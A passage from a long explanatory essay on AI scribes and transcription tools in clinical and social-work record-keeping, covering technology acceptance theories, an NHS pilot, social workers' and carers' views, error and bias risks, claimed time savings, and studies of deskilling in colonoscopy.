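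Professional guidance that plainly allows a clinician to decline a scribe is also hard to find. According to HIT Consultant, the American Nurses Association holds that "nurses must be positioned as the final authority in all care decisions" and must understand how AI outputs are produced. A nurse could cite this when she rejects a draft, but it does not bind employers or address whether she may refuse to work with drafts at all. The official documents on scribes that Atiku analysed mostly relied on clinicians to review the output, which assumes they use the tool.

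Clinicians have some indirect grounds for refusing. For example, occupational therapists in Ontario must not sign an entry without verifying it, which gives a therapist a reason to reject AI drafts she has no time to check. She would still have to write the note herself, and her manager could tell her to check the drafts faster instead.

Patients are in a stronger position than staff, because a patient's refusal normally keeps the scribe off for that visit, whatever the employer wants. This gives a doctor who dislikes the scribe, but works in a clinic that insists on it, an awkward incentive to ask for consent in a way that encourages patients to say no.

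## Does requiring a tool make professionals accept it?

When a clinic requires its doctors to use an AI scribe, they will probably use it whatever they think of it, so usage logs don't show whether they accept it. Business researchers have studied the acceptance of workplace software since the 1980s, but they based their theories mostly on people who could choose whether to use it.

### Usefulness and ease of use

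The best-known theory of technology acceptance, the Technology Acceptance Model, comes from Davis (1989), *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. Perceived usefulness is how strongly a person believes a system would improve her job performance, and perceived ease of use is how strongly she believes using it would take no effort. Davis wrote a questionnaire for each and compared 152 people's answers with how much they used, or expected to use, certain programs.

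Perceived usefulness correlated with current use at 0.63 and perceived ease of use at 0.45. Squaring these figures shows that usefulness alone could account for about 40% of the variation in use, and ease alone for about 20%. Davis suspected that ease works mainly by making software seem more useful. This is plausible for a scribe, because a doctor who finds it fiddly will count the extra effort against the time it saves. However, people reported their own use, so some of the correlation may come from a wish to sound consistent.

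AI scribes score well on these questionnaires. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* (Engan, Landstad and colleagues, 2026), 31 Norwegian physicians and psychologists rated a scribe after about four weeks, giving it 5.65 out of 7 for usefulness and 5.56 for ease of use, and 87% intended to keep using it. A weakness of the study is that all of them had volunteered. *Ambient scribe in general practice*, which used questionnaires from a later theory, has the same weakness, because only GPs willing to adopt a scribe took part.

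The standard usefulness questionnaire has six statements, on speed, performance, productivity, effectiveness, making the job easier and general usefulness. A psychiatrist could agree with all six and still think that software should not draft her assessments.

### What an order adds

Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, merged eight models, Davis's among them, into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). It has four predictors:

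- Performance expectancy is the belief that the system will help with the job.
- Effort expectancy is how easy the system seems.
- Social influence is the belief that people who matter think one should use it.
- Facilitating conditions are the support and equipment that the employer provides.

Performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence affect a person's intention to use a system, while facilitating conditions affect use directly. The strength of these effects varies with age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary.

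The researchers followed 215 employees of four organisations that were introducing new software. Using it was optional for 119 people in two of the organisations and compulsory for the other 96, who were bank analysts and public-sector accountants. Everyone answered a questionnaire after training, then one month and three months after the software was introduced. The table gives the results for the extended version of Davis's model. A coefficient of 0.20 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on a belief scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on intention to use the software, with the other beliefs held constant.

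| Belief | Use | After training | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is useful | Voluntary | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| The system is useful | Mandatory | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| The system is easy to use | Voluntary | 0.22 | 0.03 (n.s.) | 0.05 (n.s.) |
| The system is easy to use | Mandatory | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.03 (n.s.) |
| People who matter want me to use it | Voluntary | 0.02 (n.s.) | 0.06 (n.s.) | 0.06 (n.s.) |
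| People who matter want me to use it | Mandatory | 0.20 | 0.03 (n.s.) | 0.04 (n.s.) |

n.s. = not statistically significant

Venkatesh and colleagues found that other people's wishes mattered only where use was mandatory, and only early on. In five other models with a similar measure, the effect was still present at the one-month survey but gone by three months. The researchers attribute it to compliance, since people tend to go along with those who can reward or punish them. Once people know the software, they rely on their own opinion of it. Where use is voluntary, colleagues' views can still matter by changing what someone believes about the software.

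These figures suggest that requiring a tool makes staff more willing to use it for only a few weeks. By three months, the intentions of people who had no choice depended on usefulness about as much as those of people who had one. But the mandatory group was small, none of the four organisations was a hospital, and intention to use a system is a slightly odd thing to ask accountants about when they have to use it.

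The full theory explained about 70% of the variation in intention. That figure is high partly because the beliefs and the intentions came from the same questionnaires. Intention and a sense of control over using the system together explained only 35% to 39% of the variation in logged use.

The researchers also shortened the questionnaire, keeping only the four of 11 statements on facilitating conditions that were statistically most consistent with one another. This removed "I have control over using the system" and all three statements about whether the system suits the way a person works. Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge that choosing statements this way can narrow what a questionnaire covers. The missing statements may be the ones that matter most to a doctor deciding whether to use a scribe.

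### Why use is a poor measure of acceptance

*Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* tested Davis's model on an email system, with actual usage as an objective measure of acceptance. This measure makes sense when people can stop using the system. When use is mandatory, as *Inhibitors of Physicians' Use of Mandatory Hospital Information Systems (HIS)* points out, whether users like the system does not determine whether they use it.

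Recorded use can still vary when a tool is required, as it did for the analysts and accountants, whose time in the system the researchers measured. But time is also an ambiguous sign of acceptance, because correcting a bad draft takes longer than signing it unread.

Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002), in *Do I really have to?*, tested acceptance models in a bank that required its staff to use a system. They found that the relationships between beliefs and intentions differed from those in research on voluntary use. How opinions develop under a mandate seems to depend on the system. *User adoption of mandatory enterprise technology* reports that stockbrokers grew more negative over time about a system they had to use. In contrast, Lou, McClanahan and Holden (1997), in *Mandatory Use of Electronic Mail and User Acceptance*, found that satisfaction with compulsory email was similar to that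 in earlier research, and concluded that requiring email can be an appropriate strategy.

Email becomes more useful when all one's colleagues have to read it, so requiring people to use it creates part of the benefit. An AI scribe saves a doctor the same amount of time whether or not colleagues use one, which may explain the difference.

Hospital staff who cannot refuse a system may use other tools alongside it. *The Paradoxes of Digital Tools in Hospitals* (Wosny, Strasser and Hastings, 2024) reports 2023 interviews with 52 doctors and nurses from 14 Swiss hospitals about software in general. Twenty said they had to adapt to tools they could not reject, and 12 described using unauthorised ones, such as private phones and messaging apps. Yet 36 said they fully trusted the hospital's tools, so trusting software evidently does not stop people from resenting it or working around it. *User Response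 to Mandatory IT Use* (Bhattacherjee, Davis and colleagues, 2018) treats reactions like these as ways of coping, which differ between users and can change over time. A usage percentage would not show these reactions or how they vary.

### Measuring the threat to autonomy

Davis's model and UTAUT have no variable for control over one's own work, so researchers studying doctors added one, called perceived threat to autonomy. It is the extent to which a professional believes a system will reduce that control, and it builds on a 2008 paper by Walter and Lopez.

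*Issues Regarding the Implementation of eHealth* describes a record system that made clinicians choose the discharge diagnosis from a drop-down list. If the right diagnosis was missing, they had to pick a wrong one. A clinician could find such a list quick and easy to use and still object to it.

*Intention to adopt clinical decision support systems in a developing country* tests the hypothesis that a greater perceived threat directly reduces physicians' intention to use a system. *Clinician acceptance of complex clinical decision support systems for treatment allocation* adds an indirect route, in which the threat makes the system seem less useful, and this in turn lowers intention. The direct effect alone can therefore understate the total. In an invented example, one standard deviation more threat lowers intention directly by 0.15 and perceived usefulness by 0.30, and usefulness has a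 coefficient of 0.60. The total effect on intention is −0.15 − (0.30 × 0.60) = −0.33, and the direct effect is less than half of it.

A low usefulness score may be a form of protest. *Exploring critical factors influencing physicians’ acceptance of mobile electronic medical records* notes that physicians can feel uneasy when others are able to see how they treat patients, and may then deny that a system is useful. If so, a manager who responds with more training will not address the cause of the low score.

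These surveys concern decision support and electronic records, which are only loosely comparable to AI-drafted notes. A survey at a single point in time also cannot show whether doctors dislike a system because it threatens their autonomy or mention autonomy because they already dislike it.

### The pilot in the English Midlands

*The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, by Kathrin Cresswell and colleagues, describes a 2025 NHS pilot that shows how well the theories work for a scribe. The health and care system for two Midlands counties tried a scribe built into the electronic record, in general practices and hospital clinics, on a limited number of temporary licences. Some hospital staff were also using a stand-alone scribe on their phones and pasting its text into the record.

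The researchers interviewed 45 people, including managers, suppliers, doctors and medical secretaries. They also watched 16 hours of consultations in two general practices, a diabetes clinic and a children's clinic. They saw pilot users before the scribe was introduced and again about a month later.

The organisation wanted efficiency, but it was also losing control over which tools clinicians used. Many were already using scribes informally, some bought for their private practice, and suppliers were offering free access to win them over. An integrated product was meant to restore that control and end the copying and pasting, which carried safety risks. One manager said that national policy was "playing catch up" with the users.

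The participants were confident with technology and keen to try the scribe, yet none supported rolling it out fully at that stage. Some primary care staff stopped using it early, citing limited functions, inaccurate text and difficulty changing the templates and the instructions to the model. A supplier said that clinicians kept wanting to adjust these instructions, but that the organisation refused because it had not approved the new versions. People who already knew the stand-alone scribe generally preferred it, partly because they could tailor it.

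Users reported modest time savings at most. GPs had little to gain, because most already typed short notes quickly during the consultation. One said that reading the scribe's account of a patient's last visit took five minutes, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own notes.

The study followed one product for a short period, and the researchers could not estimate time reliably. The pilot did not require professionals to use the tool, but it shows the obstacles a mandate would have faced.

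### How well the theories fit

Davis's model accounts well for why the GPs stopped using the scribe. It was not useful to them, and no theory of professional identity is needed to explain their decision. But the model cannot explain why usefulness was low, and part of the reason was that clinicians could not change the templates. A questionnaire would record their lack of control as a low score for usefulness. The preference for the stand-alone scribe suggests that control mattered, although that scribe may also have been the more mature product.

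UTAUT also takes into account the support that was missing, such as quick approval of template changes. It would also predict that an order could have kept people using the scribe for some weeks. But UTAUT describes employers bringing new systems to staff, whereas in the Midlands many staff had already chosen a scribe and the employer was trying to replace it.

Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues published the NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) in *Beyond Adoption* (2017). They drew on a review of earlier frameworks and long case studies of six technology programmes, including video consultations and alarms for older people. They rate a project as simple, complicated or complex in seven domains. Complicated projects were difficult but possible to implement, while those that were complex in several domains rarely became part of ordinary care.

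Cresswell and colleagues used a different framework, but their findings fit the seven domains easily.

| NASSS domain | What happened in the Midlands |
|---|---|
| The patient's condition | Hospital clinics had a fairly narrow focus, while GPs needed referrals to many services |
| The technology | Drafts were often inaccurate, and changes to templates needed testing by the supplier |
| The value | The organisation hoped for long-term efficiency, but users did the extra work at once |
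| The people adopting it | GPs had their own quick ways of writing, and some felt "robotic" speaking for the scribe |
| The organisation | Managers had to approve the instructions that clinicians wanted to change |
| The wider system | NHS England required scribes that summarise to be registered as medical devices in April 2025 |
| Adaptation over time | The pilot was too short to show whether the effort of setting up would pay off |

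Of these theories, only NASSS covers the supplier, the regulator and the organisation as well as the user. But most hospital software would have trouble in several of these rows, and the framework cannot show which trouble made the GPs give up. FITT, the framework used at KidsAbility, has the same weakness.

### Is resistance a problem to be managed?

Critics of this research object that it takes the technology's value for granted and treats people who refuse it as obstacles. The objection is fair in the case of UTAUT, which Venkatesh and colleagues recommend to managers as a way to plan training and marketing for people "less inclined to adopt and use new systems". The statistics don't require this use, since a manager could also treat low scores as a reason to drop the software. Measuring threat to autonomy is similarly biased if the aim is to make doctors feel less threatened without giving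 them more control.

The objection applies less to NASSS, which puts much of the blame on projects and organisations. Greenhalgh, Stones and Swinglehurst had already challenged the idea of "clinician resistance" in a 2014 study of Choose and Book, an online system for hospital referrals in England. GPs used it reluctantly, if at all, despite political pressure and financial incentives. One of their reasons was that it interfered with their judgement about individual patients. The researchers doubted that rewards and punishments would overcome this kind of resistance.

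Some resistance does deserve managing, though. One doctor may call a record system a threat to her autonomy because it hides her reasoning, and another because it lets colleagues see her mistakes. Freidson would have had little sympathy for the second. Both would score highly on perceived threat, so telling them apart requires asking what they object to.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend introducing scribes gradually, to people who opt in, instead of ordering a large roll-out. Their own pilot supports this. Because the GPs were free to stop using the scribe, the region learned within weeks that the templates were too rigid for them. If the region had required it, the same GPs would probably have kept recording and rewritten the notes afterwards, and the usage logs would have shown high use despite the problem.

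## How do AI notes affect social workers' judgement?

The GPs in the Midlands pilot could stop using the scribe and go back to notes of a line or two. A social worker's record can't be that short, because it has to explain a judgement about how people live to readers who may act on it. Social Work England, the profession's regulator, requires records "documenting how I arrive at my decisions". An adult's assessment determines which needs the council has a duty to meet, and a child's record may go to a family court that is deciding whether the child can stay at home. Drawing on a trial of an AI scribe with four social workers in South Korea, Joung, Nam and colleagues also argue in *Making Visible, Making Invisible* (2026) that the notes help settle who is eligible for care and whose needs the welfare system recognises.

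Suppose a school reports that a seven-year-old boy often arrives hungry, and a social worker visits the family. The mother says her partner moved out in the spring. There are men's boots by the door, and the boy glances at his mother before he answers a question. When the social worker writes up the visit, she sees in the file that the mother had already said in January that the partner had left. She begins to suspect that he never went. An AI transcription tool working from the recording would produce an accurate account of the conversation, in which the mother says her partner has moved out. Unlike the risk scores that some child-welfare agencies use, this account wouldn't recommend anything, but a manager who read it would have less reason to worry than the social worker does.

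### The Integrated Children's System

England has already tried to shape social workers' judgement through their records. Inquiries into children's deaths kept finding information that nobody had recorded or put together, so in the mid-2000s central government required councils to adopt the Integrated Children's System (ICS), a standard set of electronic forms for work with children and families. The forms split a family's situation into fields and tick boxes, and came with time limits. A council had one working day to decide how to respond to a referral, seven to finish an initial assessment and 35 to finish a fuller "core" assessment. The software tracked the deadlines, and government judged councils by how often they met them.

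Karen Broadhurst, Sue White and colleagues spent two years observing children's services in five local authorities. In *Performing 'Initial Assessment'* (2010), they describe how teams kept up with the work. Some sent referrals back for more information, which gave them more time. A returned referral looked fine on the computer, whatever was happening to the child. Some teams directed families to other services. Workers also copied text between siblings' records, because the system required a separate record for each child. The researchers attributed these practices not to laziness but to the forms and deadlines, which they called "latent conditions for error", meaning weaknesses in a system that do no harm until somebody is rushed or unlucky.

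The government then asked Eileen Munro, a professor of social policy at the London School of Economics, to review child protection. Her final report, *A Child-Centred System* (2011), concluded that the system had come to focus too much on following procedure and too little on whether children were getting help. She recommended merging initial and core assessments, removing their national deadlines and leaving more to professional judgement. She also wanted recording systems to preserve a continuous story of each family, which the ICS forms had broken up. In 2013 the government replaced the two assessments with a single one, with a limit of 45 working days.

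Social workers still had a lot of paperwork after the reform. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time on reading and writing of various kinds. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (Research in Practice, 2025), a report for the Department for Education, cites a survey of 350 social workers. They worked an average of 45 hours a week, spending 29 on computer work and paperwork and 11 face to face with families.

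Social workers had no time to fill in the boxes on ICS forms. An AI transcription tool fills in such boxes by summarising the conversation into a template that the council has chosen. A manager could at least tell from a thin ICS form that somebody had been in a hurry, but can't tell from a full form drafted by a language model whether anyone thought about it.

### What social workers report

The main British study of these tools is *Scribe and Prejudice?* (February 2026), from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* project. The Institute is an independent body that researches the effects of AI on society. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews in 2025 across 17 councils in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers who had used the tools and otherwise with managers and technical experts.

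Many of the social workers reported benefits from the time they saved, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, gave examples in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. Some social workers had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Some were working close to nine to five for the first time in years. One used the time to message children and ask how school had gone, which was more contact than the law required. Neurodivergent and disabled staff sometimes found the tools transformative, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation specialising in adult social care law.

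People who had tried a tool and given up were probably less likely to be interviewed, so this enthusiasm may not be typical. It is still hard to dismiss, because social workers have often disliked new software. Parker (2026), who works at the Institute, notes in *Scribe and prejudice* that its earlier research found that data-driven tools conflicted with professional judgement. In these interviews, by contrast, many social workers thought the tools supported their practice.

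Part of the reason may be that social workers could decide how to use the tools. Some recorded conversations and used the tool's summary. Some recorded but wrote their own reports, and others never recorded and instead dictated or typed their notes into the tool afterwards. Many preferred to use it in meetings with other professionals. Some avoided it with people who had paranoia or schizophrenia, and some worried about using it with children who had bad memories of recorded police interviews. A usage target would interfere with these decisions about particular people. One team leader told the researchers that targets, such as bigger caseloads or quicker appointments, could come later.

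Official rules were little help with these decisions. Some councils banned the tools from assessments required by law, while others allowed or encouraged them if the person consented and the worker checked the draft. Only some police forces prohibited AI recording in joint meetings about children. Front-line workers often decided the policy themselves, as Lipsky might have expected.

### Errors that matter more in a case file

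In one interview, a social worker described an AI draft that mentioned suicidal ideation although the client had never talked about suicide. *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), quotes the worker's concern about what might have happened if the entry had reached the case notes. The worker had checked the draft and removed the entry. Otherwise, the next professional to read the file might have treated the client as a suicide risk, and if the client was a parent, the entry could have counted against them in decisions about their children.

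An error like this may be hard to disprove later. According to Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, the tools delete the audio after 30 days as standard, so a family court would lose the best evidence of what someone had said. English councils must keep the case record of a child in care until the child's 75th birthday. An adult who asks for their file decades later could find a statement that nobody made and have no recording to check it against.

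Other faults were less dramatic. Drafts mentioned the weather or the family's pets when the important point was that a child's parents were having intense arguments at home. Several social workers found the wording "very academic and very formal", and one called how a tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. This is partly a matter of style, but families also read these summaries, and a mother who can't recognise herself in a formal one will find it harder to challenge.

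Bias may be the hardest fault to catch. In 2025, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics had several language models summarise the care records of 617 adults, once with the person described as a man and once as a woman. Summaries by Google's Gemma tended to play down the women's needs, while those by Meta's Llama 3 did not. Both models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for the tools that councils use now. A social worker checking a draft sees only one version, so even if every sentence about an 84-year-old woman is true, the worker can't tell whether the model would have made the same facts sound more serious for a man. Parker gives persistent gender bias as an example of something a front-line worker might miss.

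### What does it mean to check a draft?

The councils and software companies made social workers responsible for checking drafts. The social workers accepted this as part of their job but disagreed about what checking involved. According to CELCIS, some went through every line and so saved no time. Others took two minutes to look for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the council's system. CASCAIDr reports that some interviewees saw "loads and loads of risks", while for others the main risk was forgetting to press record.

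No interviewee told the researchers that AI errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen them in colleagues' records. Some interviewees had probably missed errors in their own, though they may all have been unusually careful. Councils could check by comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings before the audio is deleted, but their evaluations mostly measured efficiency. CASCAIDr lists hours saved, assessments completed, visits per worker and waiting lists as the usual measures, and says there is almost no systematic evidence on the quality or fairness of decisions.

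Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural council in Scotland, has added a second check. Its director of social work, Stephen Morgan, told the CELCIS webinar that first-line managers review records to make sure they are personal to the child and don't look as though AI wrote them. This may improve the language, but a manager who wasn't at the visit can't tell whether an entry is false, and a draft that a worker has made to sound personal might be harder to question.

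The Department for Education published England's first joint guidance on AI in children's and adults' social care, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, on 20 November 2026. The guidance is non-statutory, so it has less force than the rules that once made councils use the ICS. Isabelle Trowler, the government's chief social worker for children, said at the launch that organisations must take responsibility for governing the use of AI and supporting staff. Her statement shifts the emphasis away from individual workers, who the Institute had found were carrying most of that responsibility.

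### What carers think of AI notes

The public cares a great deal about whether anyone checks AI notes. Meers and colleagues surveyed 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and analysed the answers of 1,102. About half looked after someone who had been through a council needs assessment. Each carer read one of three versions, assigned at random, of a story about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during a social worker's home assessment. In the first version, the social worker typed notes on a laptop. In the second, an AI tool recorded the meeting and wrote a summary, which the social worker reviewed and corrected. In the third, the social worker used the AI summary without checking it. The carers then rated the fairness of the process on nine measures.

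| Average rating out of 5 | Social worker's notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| Treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |

The carers' ratings of the social worker's notes and a checked AI summary showed no statistically significant difference on six of the nine measures. They rated the checked summary lower than the notes on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only necessary information. They rated the unchecked summary lowest on every measure except collecting only necessary information.

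The carers judged a hypothetical case in which they knew whether the social worker had checked the notes, which a real client can't know. The story also described a proper review, with corrections where necessary, whereas the two-minute read that some social workers described may fall between the second and third versions. The result therefore supports AI notes only to the extent that councils can make sure social workers check them.

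Carers also wrote comments, which the researchers sorted into four attitudes: enthusiastic, cautious, resigned and resistant. Even the enthusiasts wanted a person to oversee the tool. Meers told the CELCIS webinar that most carers were cautious. They wanted a clear chance to consent, and many thought that the person being assessed should see the summary and correct it. Letting people correct their summaries would help with errors that a social worker is badly placed to notice, because people like Alex know what they said. It would help less with the mother with the boots by the door, who might be happy with her summary.

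### How much time do councils save?

Most published figures on time come from councils' pilots. Over 40 English councils have piloted Magic Notes, a leading AI transcription tool from the British company Beam.

| Council | Reported result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwell | 63% less administrative time | The council's account of its Magic Notes trial |
| Swindon | 63% less administrative time; writing up an assessment took 1.5 hours instead of 4 | A council pilot that the government publicised without naming the tool |
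| Dumfries and Galloway | Up to nine hours saved a week | Staff reports and council data on Magic Notes, as its director described them |

None of these figures comes from independent researchers. The Department of Health and Social Care's press release *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) gives Swindon's figure without the number of staff or the method. A cut from 4 hours to 1.5 is 62.5%, which rounds to 63%, so the headline figure for "administrative time" may be the saving on writing up one kind of assessment rather than on all of a social worker's desk work. Sandwell's identical percentage may be a coincidence, or the councils may have calculated their savings in the same way.

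According to the press release, the assessment conversation also fell from 90 minutes to 30. Part of that reduction could be time the social worker used to spend typing. Some staff in Dumfries thought note-taking took up 30% to 40% of certain complex meetings, but cutting even 40% would only shorten a 90-minute conversation to 54 minutes. If the other 24 minutes were time with the client, Swindon's result is a poor example of a tool that gives people more attention.

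Morgan chose the adult support and protection team for the Dumfries pilot because its work was complex and it was short of staff. He has since made training compulsory but left use of the tool optional, and about 300 of the 1,100 people the council trained now use it regularly. He says he ruled out using the saved time to give social workers more cases, which he understands some other areas have done. Before the pilot, the council had found that its children's social workers were doing nine hours of unpaid work a week. The pilot was in a different team, but the time it saved matches that figure, which suggests that the saved time might replace unpaid work.

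Research in Practice predicts the same thing. It draws on interviews with 18 people, including officials, developers and council staff, and on two focus groups held in 2024 with practitioners and managers who were using AI. Users said that their work had moved from entering information to checking what the tool had written. The paper suggests that any time left over would probably shorten social workers' long weeks, and that families might get none of it. Shorter weeks would still be a benefit, particularly in a profession that loses many people to overwork, but ministers advertise a different one.

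There is much less evidence on care workers, who write daily notes in care homes and people's own homes. Four in five care providers in England now use digital records, according to the Department of Health and Social Care, but that figure covers all electronic records and does not measure the use of AI drafting. The closest research is on visiting nurses, who may save time by recording notes on the spot instead of returning to a computer. A care worker's note that someone "ate little and seemed low" is a judgement too, and there is no good evidence yet on whether AI drafting makes such judgements more precise or more generic.

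### Does less writing mean less reflection?

One view is that AI documentation tools take away the thinking social workers do as they write. Meers and colleagues describe writing as central to how social workers assess people and form judgements. The social worker in the example noticed that the mother's two accounts didn't match only because she opened the file to write up the visit. The opposing view is that an exhausted social worker typing up notes at night isn't reflecting much either. Meers and colleagues say that routine writing often stretches into evenings and weekends.

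The history of the ICS supports the opposing view. Social workers under that system wrote constantly, but some of the text was copied from a sibling's file. In the survey of 350 social workers, paperwork took up almost two-thirds of the week, yet 32% spent no time on reflective practice and 42% spent less than an hour. They evidently didn't feel that doing the paperwork had been reflection. The argument that writing is a form of thinking can hold only for some kinds of writing, done with enough time.

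Social workers may not use the time they save on writing to reflect. Those in the Institute's study talked about shorter days and more contact with families. More contact can also improve judgement, because a social worker who isn't looking at a laptop is more likely to notice a boy glance at his mother. She then has to think about what the glance means, and the transcript won't include it.

The strongest case for the tools comes from supervision, the regular meeting in which a social worker talks cases through with a senior colleague. In Dumfries, the conversation used to stop whenever one of them had to write down a decision. Magic Notes now records the meeting and lists the actions, and staff say the conversation flows better. This is only an impression from a council that likes the tool, but it concerns the part of the week when social workers should be most likely to reflect on their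 cases.

Morgan compares Magic Notes to a Dictaphone and a typist. The comparison fits a social worker who dictates her own account after a visit, since she has to decide what mattered before she speaks. It also roughly fits one who uses the transcript as a memory aid and writes the report herself. It doesn't fit one who records the visit and accepts the summary, because a typist doesn't choose what to leave out. All three ways of working appeared in the Institute's interviews.

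The tool could also take the minutes of a meeting between six professionals without much loss to anyone's judgement. But when an assessment has to explain why a child is or isn't safe, a social worker who starts from an AI draft is exposed to the same anchoring as a doctor. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, for example by showing social workers the same recorded visit, asking half to write their own analysis and half to edit an AI draft, and comparing their decisions.

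Some councils are using AI to search case files rather than to record visits. North Yorkshire built a tool that answers social workers' questions, asked in ordinary language, from case notes, reports and other documents. In the council's time audit, finding a safety plan took an average of 10 seconds, down from 3 minutes. Software like this might help repair the broken family story that Munro complained about. If the social worker who visited the hungry boy thought to ask what his mother had said before about her partner, the tool should find the entry from January.

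## Do AI tools erode practitioners' skills?

North Yorkshire's search tool helps only if the social worker thinks to ask about the partner. She probably learned to ask such questions by reading and writing up many cases, and she might lose the habit after some years of accepting AI summaries. A colleague who has used AI drafts since qualifying might never develop it. Another might learn from the tool and come to believe that a good record is a smooth account of what the mother said.

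In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) distinguish deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling, terms they take from a guide by Abdulnour and colleagues to supervising trainees who use AI. Each needs different evidence. To find deskilling, researchers have to test experienced staff without the tool before and after a period of using it. To find never-skilling, they have to compare trainees who learned with the tool and those who learned without it. Mis-skilling would show up as the tool's typical errors in work that people did without it.

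### Losing a skill and losing control

"Deskilling" became a common term largely through Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman argued that employers make work cheaper and easier to control by separating the planning of a job from the doing of it. Managers collect the knowledge that craftsmen used to have, break the job into simple steps and hire less skilled people to carry them out. Later sociologists objected that he underrated workers' resistance and the skilled jobs that new technology creates.

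Braverman used "deskilling" to describe something managers did to a job, whereas writers on medical AI usually mean that a person gets worse at a task by not practising it. An AI scribe fits Braverman's account only partly, because it takes over the writing but leaves the judgement to the doctor. It fits better when the software also writes the assessment and the doctor only approves it.

Some writers include loss of autonomy in the definition of deskilling. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, which mostly predicts that AI will strengthen doctors, uses "deskilling" for a gradual decline in skills, clinical autonomy and decision-making together. But doctors can lose skill or autonomy without losing the other. A psychiatrist whose hospital makes her start from AI drafts can lose control of her notes and still write excellent assessments for a textbook. A GP who owns his practice and chooses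 to use an AI scribe at every visit keeps his autonomy, but after ten years he may struggle to write up a complicated patient without it. Each loss can also worsen the other, since a doctor who can no longer write a good assessment will find it harder to recognise a bad draft.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Direct evidence that experienced doctors get worse after using AI comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-spotting software at the end of 2021. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done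 without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre while doctors got used to the software.

Before the AI software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

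The patients may have changed, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. In her appraisal *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) names differences between the patients as a major concern. She also points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. Doctors who worked faster would have missed more adenomas, whether or not they used AI.

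The results from the AI days are also consistent with a change in patients. In the same three months, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved without it. An earlier trial found that this software raises detection by about a fifth, which would imply a rate of about 34% if the patients and the doctors' skills had stayed the same. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at detection. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

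The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose change was small enough to be chance. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they started highest. Unusually high rates in one quarter tend to return to more ordinary levels anyway, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the drop at those centres. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

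### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors worked without polyp-spotting software, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
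| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial) |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443 | 5,013 |
| When researchers measured performance without AI | During the months when doctors used AI on other days | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| Measure | Share of patients with at least one adenoma found | Share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more found |
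| Experienced doctors without AI, before and after | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors without AI, before and after | Not studied | 31.9%, then 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant after adjustment for patients' characteristics. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, reaching 39.5%, but the trial could not show that they kept any of the gain.

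Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, and may have paid less attention on the days without it. If so, the effect could wear off once the software is gone. The Polish result would then reflect lapses of attention more than lost skill, which is more plausible for people with decades of practice after only three months.

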